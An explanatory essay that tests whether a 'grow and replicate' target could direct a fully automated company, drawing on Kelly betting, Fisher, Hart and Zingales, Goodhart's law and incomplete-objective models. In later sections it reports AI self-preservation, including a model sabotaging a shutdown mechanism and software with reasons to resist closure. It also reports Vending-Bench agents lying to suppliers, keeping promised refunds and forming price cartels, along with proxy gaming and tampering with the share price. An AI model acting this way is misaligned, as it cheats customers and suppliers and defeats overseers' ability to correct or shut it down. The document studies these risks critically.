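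Kelly didn't claim that everyone should follow his rule. He wrote that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He also wrote that a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings should bet the whole dollar wherever the expected gain is highest. So a company that pays out its profits and has a fixed yearly budget might reasonably take larger risks with that budget than a company that reinvests everything.

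If a company divides £100 million equally among 100 copies and each stakes everything on its own coin, about 60 will win, and the copies will have roughly £120 million between them. If the winners then fund new copies to replace the losers, the family can grow by about 20 per cent a round with little risk, as long as the coins are independent. But copies that run the same software may all make the same mistake. If they all bet on the same lithium price, there is a 40 per cent chance that the whole family goes bankrupt in the first round. The software therefore needs a rule for whether to protect each company or only the family, and an estimate of how similar the companies' mistakes are likely to be.

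### When to stop waiting

The best choice often depends on when the result is measured. In the drill example, the economy that does the research stays behind for a little over 13 periods and then pulls ahead. If the company has to be as large as possible after ten periods, it shouldn't do the research.

The time horizon also affects which companies would survive competition. Suppose 1,000 companies stake all their capital each round and another 1,000 stake 20 per cent of theirs, with each company betting on an independent coin. After ten rounds, about six of the first group will have survived, but they will own roughly 80 per cent of the two groups' combined capital. After 20 rounds, there is about a 4 per cent chance that any of them are left. Kelly's result supports the prediction that competition favours a certain kind of cautious growth, but only over a long enough period. *On the Extensive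 Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* finds that this period can be long when risks are high, as they are in many business ventures.

Leaving out the deadline doesn't help. In the earlier table, a company that earns 12 per cent becomes more valuable the longer it plans to wait before paying out. Software instructed to maximise that value could always increase it by planning to wait another year. If it kept postponing the payout for ever, investors would never get anything, and the shares would be worth nothing to them.

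### A number that owners can agree on

Owners who want different things can sometimes agree on one target for their company. The American economist Irving Fisher explained how in 1930. Suppose two people each own half of a company that has £100 in cash. One wants to repair her roof now, and the other is saving for retirement. The company could pay out the cash or invest it in a project that returns £120 in a year. Everyone can borrow and lend at 9 per cent.

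The project is worth £120/1.09 today, or about £110. If the company goes ahead, the first owner can sell her half for £55 and repair her roof, while the second can wait and collect £60. Each prefers this to receiving £50 now. If the project returned only £105, it would be worth about £96, and both would prefer the cash, since even the second owner would do better by lending his £50 at 9 per cent.

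This result, Fisher's separation theorem, means that the company doesn't have to ask its owners when they want to spend their money. It can maximise its market value and let them borrow, lend or sell shares as they like. This is a good argument that a number can replace some goal-setting, but the number is market value rather than growth. The project that returns £105 would also make the company bigger, even though neither owner wants it.

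Jensen (2001), in *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, also argues that a company needs a single measure, because it is logically impossible to maximise in more than one dimension. If the directors of a battery company want both more sales and fewer fires, for example, they haven't told the software what to do when a cheaper battery would increase both sales and fires. Having two goals also makes it harder to hold anyone accountable, because poor sales can always be excused as caution. According to Jensen, two hundred years of economics imply that society is best off when every company maximises its total market value, provided there are no monopolies and no externalities, which are effects on other people that a company doesn't pay for.

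A single measure can still include several aims. For example, software could maximise "market value minus £50,000 for every battery fire", which is one number. Jensen's argument gives people a reason to decide how much fires matter, but it doesn't determine what the figure should be.

Fisher's result also needs markets that price everything the owners care about. Zierhut and Hara (2025), in *Shareholder Unanimity*, survey fifty years of research on what happens when some risks have no market price. Suppose a new battery will be profitable only if a neighbouring country bans petrol cars, and nobody trades contracts on whether it will. One owner runs a petrol station there and would welcome the battery as insurance, while another makes charging cables and already depends too heavily on the ban. They can disagree about the battery even if both care only about money and agree on how likely a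 ban is. Zierhut and Hara conclude that profit isn't well defined in such cases. Owners can still agree under certain conditions, though not necessarily on maximising profit.

Hart (1979), in *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies*, found one such condition. Even if some risks have no price, shareholders will want a company to maximise its market value as long as every company is negligible compared with the whole economy. A successful growth-and-replication company would eventually break this condition. If it made most of the world's batteries, for example, a shareholder who was buying an electric car might prefer lower battery prices to higher profits.

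### When owners care about more than money

So far, the owners have cared only about what they can consume. Hart and Zingales argue that ordinary shareholders also have ethical concerns. Someone who pays extra for an electric car to reduce pollution may also want the companies she holds shares in to spend money on reducing it.

In their example, a company can make $100 without polluting, or $150 while causing $60 of damage to other people. Market value favours the second option. A shareholder who cares about the damage as much as about her own money would choose the first, because $150 − $60 is only $90. If she gives the damage a weight of λ, she will vote against polluting when:

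100 > 150 − 60λ, or λ > 5/6

If shareholders could repair the damage for $40, they should let the company pollute, take the extra $50 and pay for the repairs. Hart and Zingales accept this reasoning for charity, since shareholders can donate money just as well as a company can, but they doubt that shareholders can always reverse a project such as drilling for oil.

Zingales (2019), in slides also titled *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, asks whether the retailer Dick's Sporting Goods should stop selling guns even if this reduces its value, and whether Marathon Oil should stop burning off gas at its wells. We can use market value to measure what these decisions would cost, but not to decide whether they are worth it. Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, note that some shareholders have pushed companies to do things that may lower their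 market value, which is hard to explain if these shareholders care only about returns.

Even when most shareholders would vote for the clean option, they may not get it. Suppose investors expect a company to stay clean, so its shares are worth $100 in total. A bidder who cares only about money could offer $120 and then switch to the dirty option, which would make the company worth $150. Each small shareholder knows that her own shares won't decide the outcome, so she sells. The opposite bid doesn't work, because someone who pays $150 for the dirty company and cleans it up is left with a company worth $100. Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift", though they think it has become less serious in the United States, where hostile bids are now much harder. Amoral drift gives the prediction claim some separate support, but it moves companies towards profit, not necessarily towards growth.

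Hart and Zingales also question the common view that competition drives out good behaviour. If rivals' dirty methods push the price of batteries so low that a clean factory can't cover its costs, shareholders lose less profit by refusing to pollute, and may be more likely to refuse. In their simple model, however, refusing means closing the factory, which would leave only the dirty companies in business.

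### Cases nobody foresaw

Founders could try to write their ethical choices into the company's charter. Hart and Zingales think this is probably infeasible, because the right decision depends on future circumstances that are hard to describe in advance. Economists call a contract that leaves such decisions open an incomplete contract. In 1986, Hart and Sanford Grossman argued that ownership matters largely because it gives the owner the right to make those decisions. If nobody can overrule a fully automated company, its software makes them instead of the shareholders and directors who would in an ordinary company.

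Someone who favours the growth-and-replication objective could reply that the instruction has no gaps. A rule such as "use lithium batteries" becomes outdated when somebody invents a better battery, but software instructed to maximise market value can compare the two batteries, even if the founders never imagined the new one. A target has this advantage over a list of rules, and it probably covers most of the surprises a company meets.

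The instruction to grow and replicate can become unclear in some situations. Suppose a larger rival offers to buy the company for twice its market value, intending to delete its software. The company should accept if its goal is value for current shareholders, but refuse if its goal is more companies like itself. Similarly, if the company splits into two halves, it has either replicated or shrunk, depending on what "itself" means.

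Other surprises don't affect the target. Doctors might discover that fumes from the new batteries cause illness 20 years later, in people who have no claim against the company. The software could estimate the effect on market value perfectly and still have no reason to stop. Somebody would have to change the objective, which nobody is supposed to do under the design claim.

### Which goals a number can set

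Taking all this into account, a careful founder might write something like this:

*Maximise the expected logarithm of the combined market value of this company and all its descendants, adjusted for inflation, 30 years from now. Deduct £50,000 for every battery fire.*

This would settle many decisions. The company should develop the new chemistry, unless it is too risky, and refuse to buy the machine that earns 6 per cent. It should fund a competing copy only if a rival would otherwise take the customers. Maximising the expected logarithm leads to Kelly's stake in the coin game, because it is the same as maximising typical growth. Software could also set prices, close bad factories and choose suppliers without asking anyone what the company is for.

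However, the founder has already set much of the goal herself. She decided to count descendants, avoid ruin, wait 30 years and treat a fire as equivalent to a loss of £50,000. None of these decisions follows from "grow and replicate", and another founder could reasonably have chosen differently. The short instruction is therefore too incomplete to direct a company, though a longer one might be sufficient, at least for ordinary business.

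People could make some of these choices once and not revisit them. If the founder chooses a slightly odd measure of size or too cautious an attitude to risk, the software still has a definite instruction to follow, and the result may be tolerable. It is much harder to decide in advance which harms matter, since people discover new ones, or what "grow" and "replicate" should mean in cases like the split or the sale.

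When the 30-year deadline arrives, somebody also has to decide what the company should do next and who should get the money. The founder could instead tell the software to always look 30 years ahead of the current date, but then the day for paying anyone might never come.

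## How a growth target comes apart from what people want

Under the founder's longer instruction, the software still pursues a number. She presumably wanted good batteries, satisfied customers and some money for her family, and chose market value because it tends to rise when a company provides these things. Market value is therefore a proxy objective, a measurable target that stands in for what people want but can be met without providing it. Sales, battery capacity and the number of copies are also proxy objectives.

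In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people try to use it to control something, which became known as Goodhart's law. Growth may be a fairly good sign that a company serves people well, but it becomes a worse sign when the company pursues growth for its own sake.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which a measure can fail. In the regressional form, the measure is the goal plus random noise, so picking the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose the battery company has 100 branches, which grew by 5 per cent on average last year, and it copies the one that grew by 25 per cent. If skill and luck vary equally between branches, and both follow a bell curve, about half of the winner's 20-point lead was luck, and its copies should grow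 by about 15 per cent. Copying the winner was still the best choice. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that this form is the easiest to deal with, because statistics can correct for the luck.

According to *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), if very large errors in the scores are common enough compared with very large successes, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a worse result. For example, a branch that reports growth of 4,000 per cent is more likely to have misplaced a decimal point or committed fraud than to be exceptionally well managed. If it committed fraud, a company that copies its top-scoring branch would copy the fraud too.

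The extremal form appears when a measure goes beyond the range in which it used to work. A small battery maker can usually grow only by selling batteries that people prefer, so all the evidence from its early years would support growth as a target. Once it makes most of the world's batteries, it may grow faster by buying the mines its rivals depend on. *Embedded Agency* points out that such failures are hard to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up.

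In the causal form, someone raises the measure without changing what made it a good indicator. Reliable batteries please customers and bring repeat orders, so repeat orders normally indicate satisfaction. If the software signs customers up for automatic reorders that are hard to cancel, repeat orders rise even though the batteries are no more reliable.

The adversarial form involves somebody else with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras. Similarly, if a parent company funds whichever subsidiaries report the highest sales, two of them can raise their sales by selling the same pallet of batteries back and forth. The parent's software is then in the same position as the officials, rewarding a number that others can inflate. But if the founder judges the parent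 by its growth, the software can also benefit from the inflated sales, as the breeders did from the extra cobras.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) judged the AI models in its experiments too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but warned that later models might. Researchers have since watched for this behavior in experiments with AI agents that run small businesses.

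### When only part of the job counts

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a related problem in ordinary jobs where the employer can measure only some parts of the work. Rewarding the measured parts makes people work harder on them but give less attention to the rest. Factory workers paid for each battery they finish may check the batteries less carefully and neglect the machines. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina tried to improve her own performance rating by giving her geography pupils the answers to a state test.

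In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not his attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some attention to detail. She can offer him a fixed sum plus a bonus in proportion to the measured result. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best bonus is zero, because in their model any bonus for speed, however small, makes the builder put all his attention into speed.

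They saw a similar pattern in fast food. A franchise owner kept at least 90 per cent of the restaurant's sales, while the manager of a company-owned restaurant in the same chain typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A bonus could have led the manager to neglect things that are hard to value, such as the business's long-term condition.

A fixed wage works only if people do some of the job without a reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that workers enjoy working up to a point, and that within this limit they will divide their time as the employer asks. Software whose only objective is growth has no similar willingness to work, and removing the reward for growth would leave it without an objective.

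Their theory also suggests giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. An automated company could have one program that maximises output and another that protects quality. But somebody would have to define quality for the second program and decide which program takes priority when the two conflict.

### Ten units of effort

Suppose a battery company can divide 10 units of effort between quality (q) and manipulation (m), such as exaggerating how long its batteries last:

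measured growth = q + 1.5m

benefit to customers = q − m

| Quality | Manipulation | Measured growth | Benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | −10 |

A human manager might choose the second row, where she exaggerates a little and customers still benefit. Software that fully optimises growth would choose the last row, where growth is 36 per cent higher than under the human manager but customers would be better off if the company didn't exist. An owner who sees only the growth column would conclude that the software is the better manager.

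The result depends on manipulation adding more to growth than quality does. If a unit of manipulation added only 0.9 to growth, the software would put all its effort into quality, and customers would prefer it to the human manager. The example also assumes that manipulation never becomes less effective. If growth were q + 1.5m − 0.05m², the software would stop at 5 units of manipulation, and customers would neither gain nor lose. Optimising harder therefore makes a badly chosen target more dangerous, but it isn't always harmful.

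### An incomplete list of what people value

A company can also do harm without deceiving anyone. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an AI system whose objective includes only some of the things people care about. Resources are limited, so beyond a certain point the system can get more of one thing only by giving up some of another.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a website recommends content, and people value four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best split gives each 5, for a total of 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement ends up with about 7.1 of each and nothing of the other two, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, total value rises at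 first, then levels off and falls, so anyone who judged the system by its early results would have approved of it.

Their main theorem is more drastic. Pick any level of value, however low. A system that keeps optimising an incomplete objective will eventually push total value below it, if two conditions hold:

- Going too far in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level of value, the feasible states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. This can happen, for example, because each extra battery is worth less to people than the last while costing more of everything else.
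- At least one of the things missing from the objective can get bad enough. Groundwater near a lithium mine might qualify, but the look of the packaging probably wouldn't.

The theorem doesn't establish how soon this happens. It also assumes that the system gets as much of its target as the world allows, whereas most companies run out of money or customers long before that. But the growth-and-replication objective fits this assumption unusually well, because no size is large enough to satisfy it.

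One of the remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer is for the system to leave everything outside its objective unchanged, so that any gain on the objective is a real gain. But a battery company would need to know what to leave unchanged, and that may include things people haven't thought of yet.

People could instead give the system a new objective at regular intervals or switch it off. This achieves nothing in the worst case, where the system destroys things for tiny gains and so does harm as soon as it starts. If the system isn't wasteful, people can tell it to pursue the things they currently care about most and replace the list before the balance shifts too far. In the model, combining regular updates with the first remedy leads to the best possible outcome.

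Regular updates to the objective work only if the system changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't stop them from changing the objective. Annual updates might be too infrequent for a company that doubled in size every 1.2 years, like Binder's fastest-growing economy. Such updates are also a direct problem for the design claim, since people who regularly revise the objective are still setting the company's goals.

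Adding the missing items to the objective may not be enough if the objective still rewards growth. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small reward for a means can outweigh the reward for the end. Suppose a company takes 50 years to grow large enough to pay its owners £100 million, and has to start again after paying them. The payments average £2 million a year. If the objective also credits the company with £5 million for every year it stays large, the company scores highest by staying large and never paying its owners.

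### Work that nobody can afford to check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) compares two costs for every task. The cost of having software do the task falls as computing power grows. The cost of having a person check the result depends on the person's wage and experience, and on how long mistakes take to appear. A programmer may spot an error in seconds, but nobody can be sure that a new type of battery lasts eight years until some of those batteries have lasted that long.

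Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that software can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. If software is cheaper at 90 tasks out of 100 and people can afford to check 50, the gap is 40 percentage points. If only 45 of the 50 checked tasks are among those 90, then 45 automated tasks go unchecked, slightly more than the gap suggests. Catalini and colleagues treat this unchecked work as the real source of risk.

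Companies have a reason to automate those 45 tasks anyway, because they save money now and other people may bear the cost of a failure. Some of the output will be what Catalini and colleagues call "counterfeit utility", which passes the tests but isn't what people wanted:

counterfeit output = (1 − alignment) × unchecked share × amount of automated work

Alignment here measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the software follows human intentions. If it is 0.8 and half the automated work goes unchecked, a tenth of the automated work is counterfeit. One of their examples is an automated fund that earns steady returns by taking hidden risks, until it collapses as the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management did. If such output keeps spreading, they expect a "Hollow Economy", in which measured production soars while people lose control and get less of what they need.

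Using AI to check AI may not help much, even though it is cheap. If a program misses one battery flaw in ten, and an independent checker also misses one in ten, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both. But if the checker is a copy of the program, it may miss the same flaws, and one in ten would still get through. Human checkers could also become scarce, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and automation removes the junior jobs where they learn.

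Catalini and colleagues think society can avoid the Hollow Economy by investing in better monitoring tools and in simulated practice for human experts. They also recommend software that switches to cautious routines when nobody can check it. Their paper presents a theoretical model and doesn't measure the gap in any real economy. In the model, the gap widens because they assume that computing power keeps growing faster than people's ability to check. That is plausible, but AI could also make checking much easier.

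Slow feedback may be the most serious part of the problem for a company with a growth objective. If the company doubles in size every 1.2 years and its batteries fail after eight years, it will have grown about 100-fold by the time the first ones fail.

### Rules and loopholes

In his Slate Star Codex post, Alexander doubts that it would work to keep the simple objective and forbid the worst ways of pursuing it. He imagines a company that would profit from paving over the Amazon, which Brazil forbids. The company then has a reason to look for a loophole. Alexander thinks a sufficiently superintelligent company would always find one, and adds that Bostrom is also very doubtful about combining goals with prohibitions.

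To test this claim, suppose the battery company can use its ten units of effort to manipulate its growth in three ways. Per unit of effort, exaggerated claims add 1.5 to growth, fake reviews add 1.4 and hidden fees add 1.2, and each takes 1 from customers. If the government bans exaggerated claims, the software switches to fake reviews. Growth falls from 15 to 14, and customers are no better off. If the government then bans fake reviews, the software switches to hidden fees. If the government bans those too, and the software has not found another trick that adds more than 1, it puts all its effort into quality.

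So rules can work without closing every loophole if they leave honest work as the best option. Airlines show that this is possible in a competitive industry, but it is harder when software can invent new tricks faster than a legislature can ban them. Alexander's "always" may be right for a superintelligence, but a fully automated company need not be nearly that clever.

A penalty inside the objective can also have loopholes. The founder told the software to deduct £50,000 for every battery fire. The company could respond by making safer batteries, or by recording fires as "heat events".

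### Tampering with the share price

Alexander also predicts, half jokingly, that automated companies might hack into the stock market to raise their own share prices, perhaps setting every price to infinity and never doing anything again. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example of a teacher who changes her pupils' grades, which makes the grades useless as a measure of learning.

Hacking may not be necessary. Suppose a company has a million shares, which trade at £100 each, so its market value is £100 million. One of its subsidiaries sells 1,000 shares to another at £200 each. If the objective uses the latest price, market value has doubled to £200 million, although only £200,000 has moved between the subsidiaries. Most countries forbid such trades, and an average price over many independent buyers would be harder to fake. But somebody still has to choose which price the objective uses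 and stop the company from manipulating it.

This kind of tampering is a bigger problem for the design claim than for the prediction claim. Companies that actually expand should drive out a company that fakes its growth and then stops working, but until then a founder who wanted batteries gets none. The software also has a reason to stop anyone who tries to correct the price.

### Why the software would resist closure

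A company can't grow after someone closes it, so a growth target gives the software running it a reason to avoid closure, even if nobody programmed it to survive. If a company expects to be worth £100 million if it stays open, and has a 10 per cent chance of being closed, removing that chance is worth up to £10 million to it. It could spend the money on safer batteries, but also on lobbying or on moving its data abroad. It has the same kind of reason to resist a pollution limit that would slow its growth.

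The founder's instruction makes this much worse. She chose the expected logarithm of market value as the target to prevent reckless bets, but the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Software that followed this target literally would give up almost everything the company owned to remove a one-in-a-million chance that the company and all its descendants would close.

Replication makes closure harder too. If ten copies operate under ten independent governments, and each government has a 50 per cent chance of closing its copy, the chance that all ten close is about 0.1 per cent. Alexander gives the example of an automated ride-sharing app that pays anyone who lends it computing power. The government could arrest the programmer, but Alexander thinks it couldn't destroy the app without arresting every driver and passenger. A battery factory is easier to close because it stays in one place and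 needs electricity.

There is some experimental evidence that AI systems may interfere with a shutdown to finish a task. Catalini and colleagues describe 2025 tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs while working on maths problems. It still sabotaged the mechanism in 7 of 100 runs when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Other models, including Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, showed almost no resistance in follow-up tests. The researchers mainly blamed training that rewards finishing tasks, so the behaviour may depend heavily on how developers train a model.

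*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) describes research on AI agents that place the same value on being switched off or changed as people do, or are at least indifferent to it. A founder could try something similar by crediting the company with the growth it would have achieved if it had stayed open. The software would then gain nothing from preventing closure. But every descendant would have to inherit this clause, and a person would still have to decide when to close the company, which is a human check that the design claim leaves out.

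### Why human companies mostly cope

A sceptic could reply that companies have pursued crude targets for centuries, and most of them still sell safe products. Alexander describes ordinary companies as having the simple goal of making money, and lists what some of them do to achieve it, including destroying the environment and funding biased science. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) argues that current business practices make the failures of metrics worse. Still, companies' record is much better than the last row of the effort table would suggest.

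Customers, competitors and courts are part of the explanation, and they could restrain an automated company too. Another part is that human managers aren't very good at optimising. But employees also play a part, because they can refuse an order, leak a document or resign. At the blood-testing company Theranos, for example, former employees told a journalist and regulators that its tests were unreliable.

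This check is more likely to work when a fraud needs more people. As a rough calculation, suppose a fraud needs the help of 200 people, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of refusing or reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 87 per cent. If the fraud needs only five people, the chance is about 5 per cent. A fully automated company needs no employees to commit the same fraud, so the chance that an employee refuses or reports it is zero.

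But real employees don't decide independently. At the American bank Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over it, and some employees said they had lost their jobs for reporting the practice. Staff can also use their power for reasons that have little to do with protecting the public. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days.

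The software running an automated battery company might well refuse to fake a safety test too. Alexander wrote in 2016 that automated companies would have only the ethical qualms that people programmed into them. But today's language models learn from human writing, and Catalini and colleagues expect them to pick up some human values that nobody programmed in. Developers also train them to refuse certain requests.

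But 200 copies of one model are much less likely to disagree with each other than 200 people. If one copy doesn't object to the test, the others probably won't either. If the copies do object, the owner can replace them all in an afternoon with a model that complies. And if nobody intervenes, companies whose software refuses to commit profitable fraud may grow more slowly than companies whose software doesn't refuse.

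## What AI agents have done when given a business and a target

AI agents have run small businesses, some simulated and some real, with instructions to make money. No published experiment appears to have told an agent to grow a company and start copies of it, so the evidence covers only profit targets.

When a business run by software goes wrong, it helps to ask whether what the agent did moved the business towards its target or away from it. An agent that sells its stock below cost is bad at its job, and a more capable one would probably stop. But promising a customer a refund and then keeping the money may bring the business closer to its target, so by Goodhart's law a more capable agent might do it more often.

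### A shop in Anthropic's office

The AI developer Anthropic let its language model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, nicknamed Claudius, was told to make profits by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the products, set the prices, searched the web, kept notes and chatted with customers, who were nearly all Anthropic employees. Staff of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, restocked the fridge for an hourly fee. They also posed as the wholesalers without Claudius knowing.

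The shop lost money. One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, which started a trend, and Claudius bought a lot of metal cubes and sold them at a loss. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up about 99 per cent of its customers. When someone pointed this out, it announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

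On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic never found out what triggered this. Anthropic warned that such episodes could spread through an economy if many agents based on similar models fail for similar reasons.

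None of these mistakes made the shop any money. Claude was too willing to give customers what they asked for, rather than ruthless about profit. Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant was the reason.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, in which Claudius ran on newer versions of Claude. It got a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared as the phase went on. These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Claudius still couldn't pay for anything itself, because Anthropic wanted a person to check each purchase.

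Anthropic also gave Claudius a chief executive, an agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. In one message, Cash set a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, told Claudius to "build the empire" and miscalculated the revenue still needed by about $64. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after Cash arrived. But Cash approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the store credits. Some nights the two agents had long exchanges about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thinks the shop may have made money despite Cash's management. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, so Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

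Anthropic helped Claudius more by making it check a product's cost and delivery time before quoting a price. Prices rose, waits grew longer, and Claudius made fewer promises it couldn't keep.

Claudius and Cash came close to breaking the law at least twice. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. A colleague then told the agents that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures, and Cash cancelled the deal. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, until someone told it that it had no authority to hire anyone. These look like failures of competence, since both agents backed down once a person explained the problem. In both cases a person also had to catch the mistake, and without the colleague the onion contract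 would have gone ahead.

Anthropic then lent the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*. One of them forged board minutes that suspended Cash's authority and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the reporters talked the agent into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt.

This slightly supports the design claim. The reporters succeeded more by posing as the people entitled to set Claudius's goal, and changing it, than by outbargaining Claudius. A company whose objective nobody can alter would have had no reason to obey board minutes, whether forged or genuine.

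### A simulated year with a vending machine

Before Project Vend, Andon Labs built a simulation of the same business. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested whether agents could keep a vending machine running over a long period. Each task, such as ordering stock or setting a price, is easy by itself, but agents often lose track of what they are doing when they have to do thousands of them.

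The current version makes the business harder to run. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can, without help. It is scored only on its final bank balance. Andon Labs told one model, Claude Opus 4.6, to "do whatever it takes" to maximise that balance.

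The target is close to growing cash by a deadline. Nothing after the deadline counts, so an agent has no incentive to keep customers coming back the next year. A real company with the growth-and-replication objective would have more reason to protect its reputation, at least where customers can find out what it did.

Scores have risen quickly. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Opus 4.6 led in early 2026 with $8,017, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 with $5,478 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with $3,591. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the table in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* with $15,515, about 31 times its starting capital. Andon Labs estimates that a person with a good strategy could make about $63,000, four times as much. Small differences between models mean little. Claude Opus 5 scored $11,182, give or take $2,094, so it may be no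 better than Opus 4.7, which scored $10,937.

### Lies, refunds and broken truces

Andon Labs also reads what the agents write to suppliers, customers and each other, and much of it is dishonest. In a variant called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. The balances below come from runs in which each model played alone, but some of the conduct comes from the Arena.

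| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 | Agreed to a refund and never paid it; fixed prices with a rival |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented competing quotes; made price agreements and broke them |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Made up price histories; misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments from suppliers, as a written policy |
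| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |

Most of this conduct increased the agents' balances, or could have. When a customer asked for his money back after buying an expired Snickers bar, Opus 4.6 agreed, then decided not to pay because "every dollar matters". It also steered its rivals towards expensive suppliers, Futurism reports. Opus 5 paid its customers a total of $8.54 in refunds across six Arena runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. These agents made or saved money at the expense of things the score didn't count, and they did so without Claudius's confusion about its job.

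Opus 5 also broke 11 price truces, compared with two for a GPT model and one for Kimi, a Chinese model. Broken truces usually make drinks cheaper, so customers might not mind them, but agents that cheat their partners could be unreliable in legitimate agreements too.

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) describes the clearest example of an agent that knew what it was doing. Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" with "plausible deniability". It refused to commit insurance fraud, even when the researchers tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that such limits depend more on how easy an act is to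 detect than on how much harm it does.

In a separate set of simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, and the earlier Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to collude, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance about one time in ten, so the comparison is only suggestive. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more chances to collude, but Andon Labs found that this didn't fully explain the difference, because a larger share of Fable 5's emails were about coordination.

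More dishonest models have not always done better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports no deception by Opus 4.8, although it still joined some cartels. It earned much less than its predecessors, partly because it fell for scam suppliers, which was incompetence and not a result of honesty. Fable 5 went back to lying and still finished behind Opus 4.8 in the Arena. In Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), all three models deceived suppliers, yet Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5. None of the three colluded, and GPT-6 Sol won three of their four Arena games.

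These results make it hard to believe that a language model's training reliably prevents it from cheating to meet a target, but they don't establish that competition among agents would drive out the honest ones. Conduct also varied widely between models that the same developer released a few months apart, so anyone who put one of them in charge of a company would have to check its behavior again after every upgrade.

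### Training on whatever wins

The models in Vending-Bench already have habits from earlier training. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou tested whether competition itself can create bad habits. They had small language models write sales pitches, election campaign messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, which chose between competing versions. They then trained the models on the winning versions. In one variant, the models also learned from the audiences' explanations of their choices.

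The models became more persuasive and less honest:

| Task | Gain in success | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Sales up 6.3% | Deceptive marketing up 14.0% |
| Winning votes | Vote share up 4.9% | Disinformation up 22.3%, populist rhetoric up 12.5% |
| Getting attention | Engagement up 7.5% | Disinformation up 188.6%, encouragement of harmful behaviour up 16.3% |

El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout, but training on the winning responses still made the models follow that instruction less. Founders who hope to combine a growth target with a few rules in the charter may face the same problem.

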